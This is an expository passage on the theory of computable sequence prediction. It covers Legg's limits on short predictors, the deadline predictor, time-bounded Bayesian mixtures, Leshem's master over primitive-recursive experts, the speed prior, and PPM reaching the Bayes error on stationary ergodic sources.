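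K̇ can also be about as large as K. For every n, there is a computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits learns and that a program of about n + 2 log₂ n bits prints. The proof combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one, which always follows the predictor with the fewest errors so far. The earlier combination of Laplace's rule and its repair did the same with two predictors. The combined predictor is computable, so it has a diagonal sequence, and at each step of that sequence the predictor it follows makes an error.

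If one of the N members made only E errors on the whole sequence, the combination would never follow a member with more than E errors. It could therefore follow each member at most E + 1 times, and after N(E + 1) steps no member would be left to follow. But the sequence goes on forever, so every member must err infinitely often.

To build the combination, one must separate the short programs that are predictors, and so answer for every string, from those that sometimes run forever. Storing the number of predictors is again enough. At step k, one tests all the short programs on all strings of up to k bits until that number of programs have answered for all of these strings. The stored number takes about n bits, which accounts for nearly all of the sequence's complexity.

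Legg says that a predictor needs special information to predict such a sequence, and that it cannot learn this information from the sequence. This is true only of computable predictors. The Solomonoff mixture learns the same sequence with at most about n + 2 log₂ n errors, so the data contain enough information to identify the pattern. A short computable predictor fails because it can't determine which programs will produce more output if it keeps running them.

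### One short predictor for every fast sequence

If the stored bits only determine how long to wait, a predictor should not need them for sequences that never require a long wait. Legg proves that such a predictor exists. After k bits of data, it runs every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output agrees with the data and continues for at least one more bit, takes the first of them in a fixed order, and guesses that program's next bit. If there are none, it guesses 1.

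This deadline predictor stores no count, so its length is short and fixed. Yet it learns every sequence that some program prints, provided that, from some point on, the program prints the kth bit within 2^k steps.

Once k exceeds both the length of such a program and the point from which it is fast enough, the program meets every deadline. The predictor can then err only by following a program that comes earlier in the order, fits the data so far and prints a wrong next bit. The true next bit rules that program out permanently. Only finitely many programs come earlier, and each can cause at most one such error, so the errors eventually stop. This form of the argument comes from Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*. In Legg's own version, the predictor settles on a single program. That need not happen, because an earlier program for the same sequence might meet the deadline only occasionally,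 but following it causes no errors because its predictions are correct.

The limit of 2^k steps is arbitrary. One can replace it with 2^(2^k), or with any other growing computable function, and the predictor's length increases only by the length of a program for that function. So if a sequence has K̇ of at least n, then for any time limit that can be described in fewer than about n bits, every program for the sequence exceeds that limit at infinitely many places. With 1,000 bits one can describe functions that grow far faster than 2^(2^k). Complex predictors are therefore needed only for sequences that are extremely slow to compute.

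Hibbard compares this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. 2^k passes that figure at about k = 400, so nothing in the universe could have printed 400 bits at the pace needed to defeat the deadline predictor. He accepts the deadline predictor as an elegant universal predictor for the physical world. But it could not run in that world either, because after k bits it runs about 2^(k+1) programs for 2^(k+1) steps each, or 4^(k+1) steps in all. At a billion steps per second, it would need more than an hour to predict the 21st bit and about 146 years to predict the 31st. It would pass Lloyd's figure at around the 200th bit. Hibbard leaves open whether any predictor that learns everything the universe can generate is also fast enough to run in it.

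This lemma affects how to read *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008), the most pessimistic summary of the subject. The paper begins with guarantees for Bayesian learners whose hypotheses include the truth, with some initial weight w. For a mixture, the bound on the total error is again logarithmic, ln(1/w). If the learner follows only the currently most probable hypothesis, the bound is 21/w. With a weight of one in a million, the bounds are about 14 and 21 million, although the second method often does much better than its bound.

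Since both guarantees fail if the true hypothesis is missing, a learner has reason to include as many hypotheses as possible, up to the class of everything computable. Legg and colleagues then restate the theorems on computable predictors and conclude that there is "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data. The diagonal argument alone establishes this. The trouble begins with data that take a very long time to compute, but their paper leaves out the lemma on fast sequences, so a reader could easily think it begins with data of moderate complexity.

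### Slower than everything it learns

Legg also remarks that the complexity theorem holds for complexity measures that include computing time, provided that flipping one bit adds little to the measured complexity. This seems to contradict the lemma that a single short predictor works for all fast sequences, however long their programs.

The two results are consistent if we count the predictor's own computing time as part of its complexity. Suppose a program's complexity at the kth bit is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it has used. At k = 100, a program that stays within the limit of 2^k steps has a complexity of at most its length plus 100, while the deadline predictor's complexity is its length plus about 202. Computing the predictor's diagonal sequence takes about as long as running the predictor, so the sequence exceeds the 2^k limit and falls outside the class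 that the predictor learns.

More generally, suppose a predictor learns every sequence that programs of up to n bits print within some time limit. Then it must either be longer than n − c bits or take more total time to make its guesses than the limit allows, up to a small overhead. Otherwise its diagonal sequence would be one of those sequences.

| Predictor | Sequences it learns | Length | Time per guess after k bits |
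|---|---|---|---|
| "Always guess 0" | Those that end in zeros | Small constant | Negligible |
| Deadline predictor | Those whose kth bit takes at most 2^k steps | Small constant | About 4^(k+1) steps |
| Counting predictor | All of complexity up to n | About n + 2 log₂ n | Finite, but beyond any limit with a short description |
| Solomonoff mixture | All computable sequences | Short definition, but no program | No finite time suffices |

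The same pattern appears among much larger classes of predictors. Leshem considers primitive-recursive predictors, whose programs fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. These programs always finish, though their running times can be extremely long. Leshem constructs a computable predictor that, on every sequence, makes no more expected errors on average in the long run than any primitive-recursive predictor. He also proves that no primitive-recursive predictor can do this, so the predictor he constructs is not primitive-recursive.

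Hibbard turns the comparison of speeds into a game in which an evader chooses each bit after seeing the predictor's earlier guesses. Whichever player has enough time to simulate every opponent that keeps to a given time limit eventually wins every round against any such opponent. Hibbard also ran the game with simple players that learn from lookup tables, where winning enlarged a player's table and losing shrank it. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the memory, though frequent random choices prevented this. The experiments show that the effect can occur on a small scale, but table lookup is much simpler than simulating all possible opponents.

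A more recent essay, *Paradigms for computation*, takes the complexity theorem to rule out any simple, general, high-performance learner. But the deadline predictor is both simple and general on every sequence that anyone could compute, and only its slowness disqualifies it. If speed is also required, the theorem does apply, but it shows only that a simple, fast predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple and nearly as fast to compute. It does not show whether such sequences occur in practice.

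*Paradigms for computation* also describes how a simple program can produce a complex predictor. The program can treat the beginning of its input as the description of a learner and run that learner on the rest. The essay's real-world example is large language models, in which a fairly simple training procedure turns a vast amount of text into a very complicated predictor. This is consistent with the theorem because the first part of the input, once fixed, counts as part of the predictor.

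Still, the input can supply only information that it contains. No program much shorter than n bits can print the counting predictor's h, so a simple process will not produce it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related result, that no algorithm can generate the information that lets a rival beat Solomonoff's method. They suggest measuring simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", which includes everything the predictor's user already has. By that measure, a megabyte of stored knowledge adds nothing to a predictor's complexity if the user already had it.

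### Generality that nobody can prove

The counting predictor exists for every n, but Legg proves that, beyond some point, one cannot identify such a predictor by mathematical proof. For any consistent system of axioms rich enough to express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that the system proves no true statement of this form for any predictor p and any n above m.

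Suppose that, for some large n, the axioms could prove that a particular predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A program could then go through all proofs from the axioms until it found one of this kind, and print p. The program needs to contain only the axioms, a routine that checks proofs, and the number n, which takes little more than log₂ n bits. Its length would therefore be an upper bound on the complexity of p. But p must have a complexity of at least n − c, which is greater than the program's length when n is large enough. So for large n, no such proof exists.

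Suppose the axioms and the search routine take 900 bits and c is 50. For n = 1,000, writing down n takes about 18 bits, so any predictor the search found would have a complexity of at most about 918 bits. The complexity theorem requires more than 950, so the search cannot find one. In this example, no such proof exists for n above about 970. Legg estimates that the limit m is of the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and universal computer. The argument has the same structure as Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove every truth of arithmetic.

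Legg infers that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful predictors, and that their development must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends this conclusion to agents that learn from rewards. The theorem is narrower, since it rules out only a proof that a particular program has this degree of generality, not writing the program down. For n = 1,000, anyone can write out the counting predictor with a blank for h, and one of the roughly 2^1001 possible entries is correct. Someone who guessed it would have a working predictor but no way to prove that it works. Adding the correct value as an axiom would make the proof possible, but it would also make the axioms about 1,000 bits longer and raise the limit accordingly.

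Experiments also could not settle whether a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, because that depends on its behaviour on infinite sequences, some of them too slow for anyone to produce. An experiment can show that a predictor does well on the data at hand, which is usually what its user wants to know. The guarantee for the deadline predictor, by contrast, can be proved in one paragraph. A predictor needs to be long, and its guarantee becomes unprovable, only when it must also learn the slow sequences.

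### How much does learning in the limit promise?

In all these theorems, a predictor succeeds if it makes a finite number of errors, with no bound on how many. A predictor whose first 10^100 guesses were replaced with coin tosses would still learn exactly the same sequences. The positive results therefore guarantee nothing about any stretch of data that a person will ever see. If the first fast program for a sequence is 100 bits long, the argument for the deadline predictor allows up to about 10^30 errors, while the Solomonoff mixture makes at most 100.

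This definition of learning is very strict. A predictor that errs only at the 10th, 100th, 1,000th bit and so on has not learned the sequence, although it is almost always right. Podnieks's predictor, which may sometimes fail to answer, is a short program whose failure rate tends to zero on every computable sequence, yet it doesn't learn them all in this sense. Legg's proof that no short predictor learns a certain sequence therefore doesn't rule out a short predictor that does very well on it.

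The diagonal sequence is the exception, since the errors start at the first bit and never stop. If a predictor answers quickly, a program can also print its diagonal sequence quickly. This is the part of the theory that matters most for predictors in actual use.

Legg considers ways to make the problem more realistic. Limiting only the time a program may take to print each bit of the sequence makes learning in the limit trivial, because the deadline predictor already succeeds. Limiting the program's memory also makes it trivial, because a machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself. Legg suggests that a realistic version would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps also consider how quickly the predictor learns. He expects this version to be much harder to analyze.

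## What does a mixture of time-bounded hypotheses guarantee?

The deadline predictor learns every sequence that some program prints fast enough, but its guarantee gives no useful bound on the errors it makes before then. A Bayesian mixture has such a bound. No program can compute this mixture over all computable hypotheses, because no program can list exactly the predictors that produce an output for every string. Limiting the hypotheses' computing time removes this obstacle.

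We can build the mixture by running every program with a time limit, say n³ steps for the prediction after n bits. If a program answers in time, the hypothesis uses its forecast, and if it overruns, we stop it and the hypothesis gives each bit probability 1/2 from then on. Every program with a time limit is therefore a predictor, so we don't have to identify the fast programs, which no procedure can do in general. The mixture includes every predictor that keeps to the limit, with its forecasts unchanged. If the weights add up to at most 1, dominance applies as before, so the mixture's log-loss regret against hypothesis i is at most −log w(i) on every sequence.

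The list of programs is infinite, but the mixture must be computed in finitely many steps. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) uses a technique of Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn that adds the programs one at a time. The paper describes it in terms of betting, which is another form of prediction. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each bit, divides all of it between 0 and 1 at even odds. If the gambler follows a predictor's probabilities, a forecast of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.8 when it is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. The base-2 logarithm of the capital is the number of bits by which the predictor has outperformed one that always gives 1/2.

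Program number i joins the mixture, with weight 2^(−i), once the data have reached 2^i bits. Until then, the mixture bets that program's share of the capital evenly on 0 and 1. After 1,000 bits, only nine programs are running. The mixture also checks that each program stayed within the time limit on every prefix of the data, so after n bits it takes about n log n times the time limit for one program. With a limit of n³ steps, one program takes at most 10^9 steps after 1,000 bits, and the mixture takes about 10^13.

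The mixture misses any gains a program would have made before joining. Capital can at most double with each bit, so program k could have gained up to 2^k bits by then, and the mixture's regret against it is at most k + 2^k bits. Like the Solomonoff mixture's bound, this one does not grow with the length of the sequence, but for program 20 it is already about a million bits.

Dominance gives a guarantee only relative to the hypotheses in the mixture. Suppose these are finite-state predictors, whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states. A very short program prints the sequence 0 1 00 01 10 11 000…, which lists all binary words in order of length. But every finite-state predictor gets half of this sequence's bits wrong in the long run, by a theorem that Leshem uses to separate finite-state prediction from stronger kinds. Matching the best finite-state predictor on this sequence is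 therefore no better than tossing a coin. The mixture is not itself a finite-state predictor, so it could do better, but its regret bound does not guarantee that it will.

### Why the mixture is slower than its members

The mixture can't always answer at least one step before the time limit. If it did, a rule that runs the mixture once and predicts the opposite of the bit it favours would need only one more step, so it would stay within the limit and be on the list. On the mixture's diagonal sequence, this rule would always be right, while the mixture would always be wrong and lose at least 1 bit on each prediction. The mixture's regret against a member of its own list would then grow without bound, which dominance rules out.

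The same reasoning applies to polynomial time as a whole, because a polynomial plus one step is still a polynomial. So no polynomial-time predictor can keep its regret bounded against all polynomial-time predictors. But Nandakumar and colleagues show that any time limit that eventually exceeds every polynomial is enough to run a mixture that covers all polynomial-time bettors. One such limit is n^(log log n), which at n = 1,000 is only about 10^10 steps and leaves each member of the mixture about a million.

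In some classes the opposite rule needs no extra resources. A predictor that repeats the last bit needs two internal states, and so does one that guesses the opposite of the last bit. Leshem points out that for this reason no finite-state predictor can match all others with the same number of states. There are 128 ways to specify a two-state predictor, counting the choice of starting state. If each gives probability 0.9 to its guess, an equally weighted mixture loses at most 7 bits more than the best of them. But the mixture has to count each machine's errors, and two states can't hold those counts. Leshem adds that for very tight time limits the diagonal construction may need some extra time, and the mixture then belongs to a slightly larger class than its members.

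Sterkenburg notes that the mixture over all computable predictors also falls outside its class. Therefore no program can run it, though a program can still run a mixture over a clocked class.

### A master for all primitive-recursive predictors

Leshem's predictor that keeps up with every primitive-recursive one is a mixture of this kind, and he works it out in full, down to the constants. He calls the members experts, and the mixture is their master. Primitive-recursive functions are, exactly, those that one can build from the constant zero, the function that adds 1, and the functions that pick out one of their inputs, using two operations. One is to feed the output of some functions into another. The other, primitive recursion, defines a function f by a starting value and a rule for the next value:

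f(0) = g, and f(n+1) = h(n, f(n)).

Computing f(n) takes exactly n applications of the rule. Repeating "add 1" gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, repeating multiplication gives powers, and repeating powers gives towers such as 2^(2^(2^2)). Every such computation ends. A program can check whether a text is a valid definition from its syntax alone, so it can list all the definitions without imposing a time limit.

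An expert consists of two such functions, a and b, of the bits seen so far. Its probability for a 1 is a/(a+b), or 1/2 if both are zero. Laplace's rule is an expert, with a equal to the number of ones plus 1 and b equal to the number of zeros plus 1. All finite-state predictors are experts too, as is Prediction by Partial Matching, a standard compression method that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the latest few symbols.

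Leshem counts expected errors instead of log loss, which requires a different way of updating the weights. Under Bayes' rule, an expert that is certain of every guess loses all its weight at its first error, even if it is right 99% of the time. Leshem's master instead multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is the probability that the expert gave to the wrong bit and η is a learning rate. With η = 0.1, a wrong guess made with certainty lowers an expert's weight by about 10%. η starts at 1 and falls by a factor of √2 each time the data double in length.

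The experts carry numbers from 0 upwards. Expert e has an initial weight of 1/((e+1)(e+2)) and joins after 2^e − 1 bits. Until then, the master's accounts treat it as if it had made the master's own forecasts. At the millionth bit only 20 experts are running. For every sequence, every expert e and every N of at least 2^e, Leshem proves that

master's expected errors − expert e's expected errors ≤ 2^e + C·√N·(1 + log(e+2)),

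where N is the number of bits and C is a fixed constant.

The proof tracks the total weight Z, the sum over all experts of initial weight times e^(−η × total loss). The master's forecast is a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, so its expected error at each step is the same weighted average of theirs. By Hoeffding's lemma, this expected error is at most the fall in ln Z at that step divided by η, plus η/8. Adding up the steps bounds the master's total by −(ln Z)/η plus one eighth of the sum of the learning rates. Dropping all terms of Z except expert e's, the step that also gives dominance, shows that −(ln Z)/η is at most that expert's total loss plus ln(1/w(e))/η. The bound still holds if the learning rate η is lowered along the way, because the powers involved are concave.

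Raising the learning rate increases the sum of the η/8 terms but shrinks the last term. A rate of about 1/√N balances the two, which explains the √N in the bound. The term 2^e covers the steps before the expert joined, assuming the worst case, in which the master was always wrong and the expert always right.

Expert 20 has an initial weight of 1/462 and joins after 1,048,575 bits. With Leshem's constants, the master makes at most 1,048,575 + 6.6√N more expected errors than expert 20 over N bits. This bound is about 1.1 million after 10^8 bits, or 1.1% of the bits, and about 7.6 million after 10^12 bits, or less than 0.001%. The average excess per bit tends to zero, although the total may grow forever.

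Expert 20, which joins after about a million bits, is a very early one. In a list ordered by length, ten-bit definitions begin at about position 1,000, and expert 1,000 joins after 2^1,000 bits. Hardly anything of interest fits into ten bits. The delay comes from the schedule, not the weights, and the proof also works for other computable schedules. If expert e joined at bit e, for instance, the master would run a million experts at the millionth bit instead of 20, and an expert with a 100-bit definition would still wait for about 2^100 bits. Leshem presents the theorem as a result about computability and does not claim that the method is efficient in practice.

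To prove that the master is not primitive-recursive, Leshem applies the diagonal construction for probabilities to any primitive-recursive predictor Q, this time with a tolerance of 1/4. This gives a sequence on which Q has at least N/4 expected errors after N bits. A fixed primitive-recursive rule produces each opening stretch of the sequence from the one before, so the sequence is primitive-recursive, and an expert that ignores the data and prints this sequence makes no errors. Q's regret is therefore at least N/4, which eventually exceeds any bound that grows like √N, so Q is not a master.

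Each expert runs within some primitive-recursive time limit, but no single such limit covers them all. Because the master adds a new expert each time the amount of data doubles, its running time eventually outgrows every primitive-recursive function.

No single expert can replace the master either. For any primitive-recursive predictor, Leshem describes a random source that outputs the opposite of the predictor's guess with probability 99%, so the predictor is wrong 99% of the time. The rule that inverts the predictor's guesses is also an expert and is wrong 1% of the time, so the master's error rate falls to 1% in the long run.

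An earlier master algorithm, in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, takes all programs as its experts and follows a selected one for longer and longer periods. An additional construction makes it computable, and it is "in a sense asymptotically optimal" against every computable strategy. The words "in a sense" are needed because, by the diagonal argument, no computable master can keep its average excess near zero against every computable predictor on every sequence.

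### A limit chosen in advance

Competing within a time limit is a much older idea than Leshem's theorem. In *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, Vovk (1989) asked how well one can estimate the probability of the next bit if the mechanism behind the sequence is simple enough. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) restate his main result in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. A probability distribution counts as simple if a machine can compute the probability of any n-bit string in at most γ(n) steps while reading at most α(n) bits of a description. The description may be infinitely long, so the machine can use more of it as the data grow. If γ is a polynomial, α grows like log n, and both are easy to compute, then a single polynomial-time predictor works for all the simple distributions.

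The logarithm keeps the number of hypotheses small. A description of 2 log₂ n bits can take only n² different values, so a predictor could try them all in polynomial time. If descriptions could be n bits long, there would be 2^n values to try.

Filan and colleagues object that someone has to choose α and γ before seeing any data. For any choice, there are larger polynomials γ′ such that the predictor fails on some distributions that are simple by the standard of γ′. A user who allowed n³ steps has no guarantee for a source that needs n⁵. Using a time limit that grows faster than every polynomial avoids the need to choose one, but the predictor then no longer runs in polynomial time.

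*Learning with Simulators* (2026) gives a newer result of the same type, for a learner that must label items as they arrive. A process with a limited running time generates the items, and the correct labels follow an unknown rule from a known set. Here too, the user must first choose a bound on the process's running time. For any such bound, there is a learner with the best possible regret against all processes within it. If the richness of the rule set is held fixed, the learner's running time is polynomial in the number of rounds and in the bound.

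### A penalty on running time

Instead of stopping slow programs, one can let them all run and give the slow ones less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2002 under the name "speed prior". The version that Filan and colleagues introduce gives a string x the probability

S(x) = the sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes to print x).

Without the division by the number of steps, this would be the Solomonoff mixture M. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution, just as adding one bit to its length does. There is no limit on running time, but the strings that no program can print within a billion steps have a total probability of at most a billionth.

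The error bound for a computable sequence follows from the same argument as for M. If a program of k bits prints the first n bits in t steps, that program alone contributes 2^(−k)/t to the probability of those n bits. The total log loss of S on them is therefore at most k + log₂ t bits, compared with at most k bits for M.

There are two ways to turn these losses into errors. The looser way adds up how far the probability of each correct bit falls short of 1. For M, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) bounds this sum by k ln 2, up to a constant, which gives the bound of about 1.4 errors per bit of program, or about 140 for a 100-bit program. The corresponding bound for S, in the form Filan and colleagues use, is 2(k ln 2 + ln t). If the 100-bit program takes n³ steps, then for n = 10^6, ln t is about 41 and the bound is about 220 errors.

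If we instead count 1 bit of log loss per error, M makes at most 100 errors and S at most about 160. The table shows both bounds for the first million bits of a sequence with a 100-bit program, omitting the constants that depend on the universal computer.

| Steps to print n bits | Bound from the summed shortfalls | Bound from 1 bit per error |
|---|---|---|
| Any number (Solomonoff mixture) | 138 | 100 |
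| n | 166 | 119 |
| n³ | 221 | 159 |
| n^10 | 414 | 299 |
| 2^√n | 1,524 | 1,100 |
| 2^n | More than a million | More than a million |

For any polynomial running time, the bound grows like log n, whereas M's bound is constant. The share of errors tends to zero even for running times longer than polynomial, as long as the logarithm of the running time grows more slowly than n. For example, if a program takes 2^√n steps, S makes at most 1,100 errors in a million bits.

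### Random environments

Filan and colleagues extend the result to random environments that are estimable in polynomial time. This means that a polynomial-time program can compute the probability of every string up to a constant factor. If L is the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, the expected excess of S over it is at most

2D + 2√(L·D),

where D grows like log n. M has a bound of the same form with a constant D. Suppose a coin lands on 1 with probability 30%, and D has reached 50 after a million tosses. Someone who knows the bias expects 300,000 errors, and S makes at most about 7,850 more, which is less than 1% of the tosses.

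The proof again relies on a form of dominance, but the fraction now shrinks as the data grow. For any estimable environment μ, Filan and colleagues describe a machine that reads its input as a number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into one interval per possible output, each with a width proportional to that output's estimated probability, and prints the string whose interval contains the number. A string x with probability μ(x) therefore has a program of about −log₂ μ(x) bits on this machine, which runs in polynomial time on typical data. After division by the running time, S(x) is still at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. The logarithm of a polynomial is a multiple of log n, which gives D.

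A shrinking fraction guarantees learning only if it shrinks slowly enough. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives each n-bit string probability 2^(−n). This is at least 2^(−n) times the probability that any environment gives the string, but the predictor learns nothing. Learning still takes place when the fraction shrinks polynomially. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that in every environment estimable in polynomial time, the gap between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over the steps, tends to zero. For M, the sum of the squared gaps is finite, which is a stronger guarantee.

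At least for log loss, the logarithm is unavoidable. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so S gives all strings of n bits together at most 1/n of the probability. The expected regret of S is therefore at least log₂ n bits in every environment, or about 20 bits when n is one million. The number of errors need not grow this way, since it depends only on which of the two bits S gives the higher probability. Filan and colleagues left open whether their loss bounds can be improved, and no improvement seems to have appeared since.

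### What the penalty costs to compute

S is computable, but Filan and colleagues' method is too slow to use. In phase k, it runs each program of length ℓ ≤ k for 2^(k−ℓ) steps and adds up the contributions of the programs that print x. After k phases, the missing contributions total at most 2/(k+1), mostly because many programs longer than k bits might finish quickly. An n-bit string typically has a probability below 2^(−n), so k must exceed 2^n before the missing part is negligible. Since k phases take more than 2^k steps, the total number of steps is doubly exponential in n, about 2^(2^n). A ten-bit string takes over a thousand phases and more than 10^300 steps.

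Schmidhuber's original speed prior takes less time to compute because it in effect counts a program's length twice. The missing part then shrinks like 2^(−k), so about 2n phases are enough, and the running time is exponential in n. Ten bits take some tens of millions of steps. If a polynomial-time program prints the sequence, the computation takes only polynomial time, because that program contributes so much early on that the rest soon stops mattering. However, this polynomial time involves a large constant, on the order of 2^200, or 10^60, for a 100-bit program.

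On deterministic sequences, Schmidhuber's version also makes only a logarithmic number of errors. On random sequences, the double counting weakens the bound. Programs for n typical coin tosses have about n bits, so the string gets a probability of about 2^(−2n). A predictor that gives each toss a probability of 1/2 loses n bits, and the bound allows Schmidhuber's version to lose n more. Filan and colleagues suspect that this version lacks a good guarantee for random sequences, but they have not proved it.

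Filan and colleagues prove that no program can compute S in polynomial time, even to within a fixed percentage of error. Suppose some program did so in n⁵ steps. It could then print the first n bits of its own diagonal sequence in about n⁶ steps, using n runs. If the program has 200 bits, the error bound for S allows about 320 errors on the first million bits of this sequence, but the program guesses all million wrong. The same contradiction arises for every polynomial. Doubly exponential time is known to be enough to compute S, but how much time it actually needs between these two bounds remains open.

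A clocked mixture with a limit just beyond all polynomials needs far less computation than S, and its regret against each polynomial-time member is constant instead of logarithmic. S still has an advantage because its constants are far smaller. A 100-bit program is at about position 2^100 in a list ordered by length, so under the schedule that Nandakumar and colleagues use, it joins the mixture after about 2^(2^100) bits. The bound of 160 errors for S holds from the first bit. Both methods must handle about 2^100 programs that are no longer than the right one. The clocked mixture limits the computation for each prediction by postponing most of these programs, while S makes few errors because it uses them all from the start.

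### When the bound is empty

In the last row of the table, the program takes 2^n steps to print n bits. The time term alone is then n bits, and the bound exceeds the number of predictions. Every predictor makes at most n errors in n predictions, so the bound gives no information and does not show that S fails on such a sequence.

The bound holds for every program that prints the data, and a faster program may print the same data as a slow one. For example, one program might count to 2^n before it prints the nth zero of 000…. The bound for this program guarantees nothing, but S still predicts the zeros very well because another short program prints them without counting.

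The rival can be a program that prints only the first part of the infinite sequence. Suppose the bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are extremely slow to compute, and all others are 0. Only 20 of the first million positions are powers of two. A program that stores those 20 bits outright might be 100 bits long and print the first million bits in 10^7 steps. At 1 bit per error, S therefore makes at most 123 errors on those million bits, even though every program for the entire sequence may be too slow to give a useful bound. For a longer stretch, the rival would be another program that stores a few more bits.

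Proving that a predictor fails requires a sequence on which it errs. Like every computable predictor, S errs on its diagonal sequence. The known method for computing that sequence takes doubly exponential time, which puts it well outside the range where the bound is informative. S still succeeds on pseudorandom sequences, which no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses, if a short and fast program generates them, but they are a problem for predictors that must be fast themselves.

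## For which sequences does the restriction cost nothing in the long run?

Every computable predictor fails on its diagonal sequence. But for many random sources, a simple, fast predictor has as low a long-run error rate on typical outputs as any computable predictor. The best-studied of these sources are the stationary ergodic ones.

### Stationary ergodic sources and the Bayes error

A random source is stationary if the probability of a pattern doesn't depend on where in the sequence it starts, so 0110 is as likely to start at the millionth bit as at the first. A stationary source is ergodic if, with probability 1, the frequency of every pattern in a single infinite output equals the pattern's probability. Repeated tosses of one coin have both properties. If someone picks one of two differently biased coins at random and tosses it forever, the source is stationary but not ergodic, because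 the frequency of ones depends on which coin was picked. A coin whose bias drifts over time isn't stationary.

The Bayes error of such a source is the lowest long-run error rate that any predictor can reach, even one that knows all the source's probabilities. A coin that gives 30% ones has a Bayes error of 30%, reached by always guessing 0. Suppose instead that a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability 10%, and a 1 by a 0 with probability 30%. Three quarters of the bits are then zeros, so always guessing 0 gives 25% errors. Repeating the last bit gives 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, which is the Bayes error. In general, the Bayes error is the probability of the less likely next bit, given all the earlier bits, averaged over the sequence.

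Sources with the same unavoidable log loss can have different Bayes errors. The best predictor of a coin with 11% ones has a log loss of about 0.5 bits per toss. A source that writes every toss of a fair coin twice also has an unavoidable log loss of 0.5 bits per bit written, since half its bits are fair tosses and the other half are certain. But the Bayes error is 11% for the first source and 25% for the second. By inequalities that Leshem states, these are the lowest and highest Bayes errors possible for a log loss of 0.5 bits.

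No guarantee can cover every sequence a random source might produce, since a fair coin can come up 1 forever. Theorems usually hold "with probability 1", which allows exceptions without identifying them. Martin-Löf's definition of randomness specifies the exceptions using tests. A test is a program that lists, for each n, some opening stretches with a total probability of at most 2^(−n). A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with one of the stretches listed for n. For a fair coin, the sequence 111… fails the test that lists the string of n ones for each n. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every such test, and the source produces such a sequence with probability 1.

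### Counting what followed each context

John Cleary and Ian Witten published Prediction by Partial Matching (PPM) in 1984 as a method of data compression. For a context length k, it finds every earlier occurrence of the last k bits and counts how often each bit came next. It then adds 1 to each count, following Laplace's rule, and converts the counts into probabilities. Boris Ryabko later combined all context lengths in a Bayesian mixture, giving length k an initial weight of 1/((k+1)(k+2)).

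The table shows the calculation after the string 01010. The last column gives each length's share of the weight after the first five bits.

| Context length | Context | What followed it before | Probability of a 1 | Current weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 three times, 1 twice | 3/7 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 twice | 3/4 | 32% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 once | 2/3 | 12% |
| 3 | 010 | 1 once | 2/3 | 5% |
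| 4 or more | 1010 and longer | nothing yet | 1/2 | 22% |

The weighted average is 0.59, so PPM guesses 1 and continues the alternation. Laplace's rule without contexts, which is the first row, guesses 0.

The mixture contains infinitely many context lengths, but all those too long to have occurred before give the next bit probability 1/2, so we can add their weights in a single step. Leshem uses this to prove that PPM is primitive-recursive. After n bits, PPM needs only counts and products over at most n context lengths, in loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance. Its running time is also at most a fixed power of n.

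### Reaching the Bayes error

*Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (Dębowski and Steifer, 2020) proves that PPM's error rate tends to the Bayes error on every Martin-Löf random output of every stationary ergodic source. It also proves that no computable predictor has a lower long-run error rate on any of these sequences.

The proof starts with log loss. For each k, the average log loss of the rule with k-bit contexts tends to that of someone who knows the true probabilities given the last k bits. By dominance, the mixture loses at most 2 log₂(k+2) bits more than this rule in total, so the difference per bit tends to zero. As k grows, the last k bits contain nearly all the useful information about the next one, so PPM's average log loss tends to the unavoidable minimum. An inequality like the one in the theorem on the Solomonoff mixture M then shows that PPM's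 forecasts are close to the true probabilities at most steps, so a predictor that guesses from them makes few avoidable errors.

A few enormous losses could distort the averages in one step of the argument, so Dębowski and Steifer require that the forecasts never assign too low a probability to either value of the next bit. PPM easily meets this condition, because after n bits it gives each value a probability of at least 1/(n+2)³.

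The theorem also covers coins whose bias no program can compute, because computable approximations to the bias are good enough for prediction. It is consistent with the diagonal argument. PPM predicts every bit of its diagonal sequence wrong, but the Bayes error is never above 1/2, so that sequence cannot be a Martin-Löf random output of any stationary ergodic source.

Leshem concludes that restricting prediction to primitive-recursive rules doesn't raise the long-run error rate on these sequences. His master, the mixture that competes with every primitive-recursive predictor, also reaches the Bayes error, because PPM is one of its experts. PPM runs in polynomial time, so a restriction to polynomial time doesn't raise the long-run error rate either.

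### Several sources on a schedule

Leshem extends the result to some sources that are not stationary. Suppose a primitive-recursive schedule determines which of finitely many independent, computable, stationary ergodic sources supplies each bit, and each source pauses while another is active. The predictor sees only the combined sequence. Even the best predictor must expect as many errors as the sum of each source's Bayes error times the number of bits it has supplied. The master's errors exceed this sum by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the length of the sequence, and no computable predictor does better in the long run.

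The proof uses an expert that has the schedule built in and runs a separate copy of PPM for each source. This expert is primitive-recursive, so the master eventually predicts about as well, without being given the schedule.

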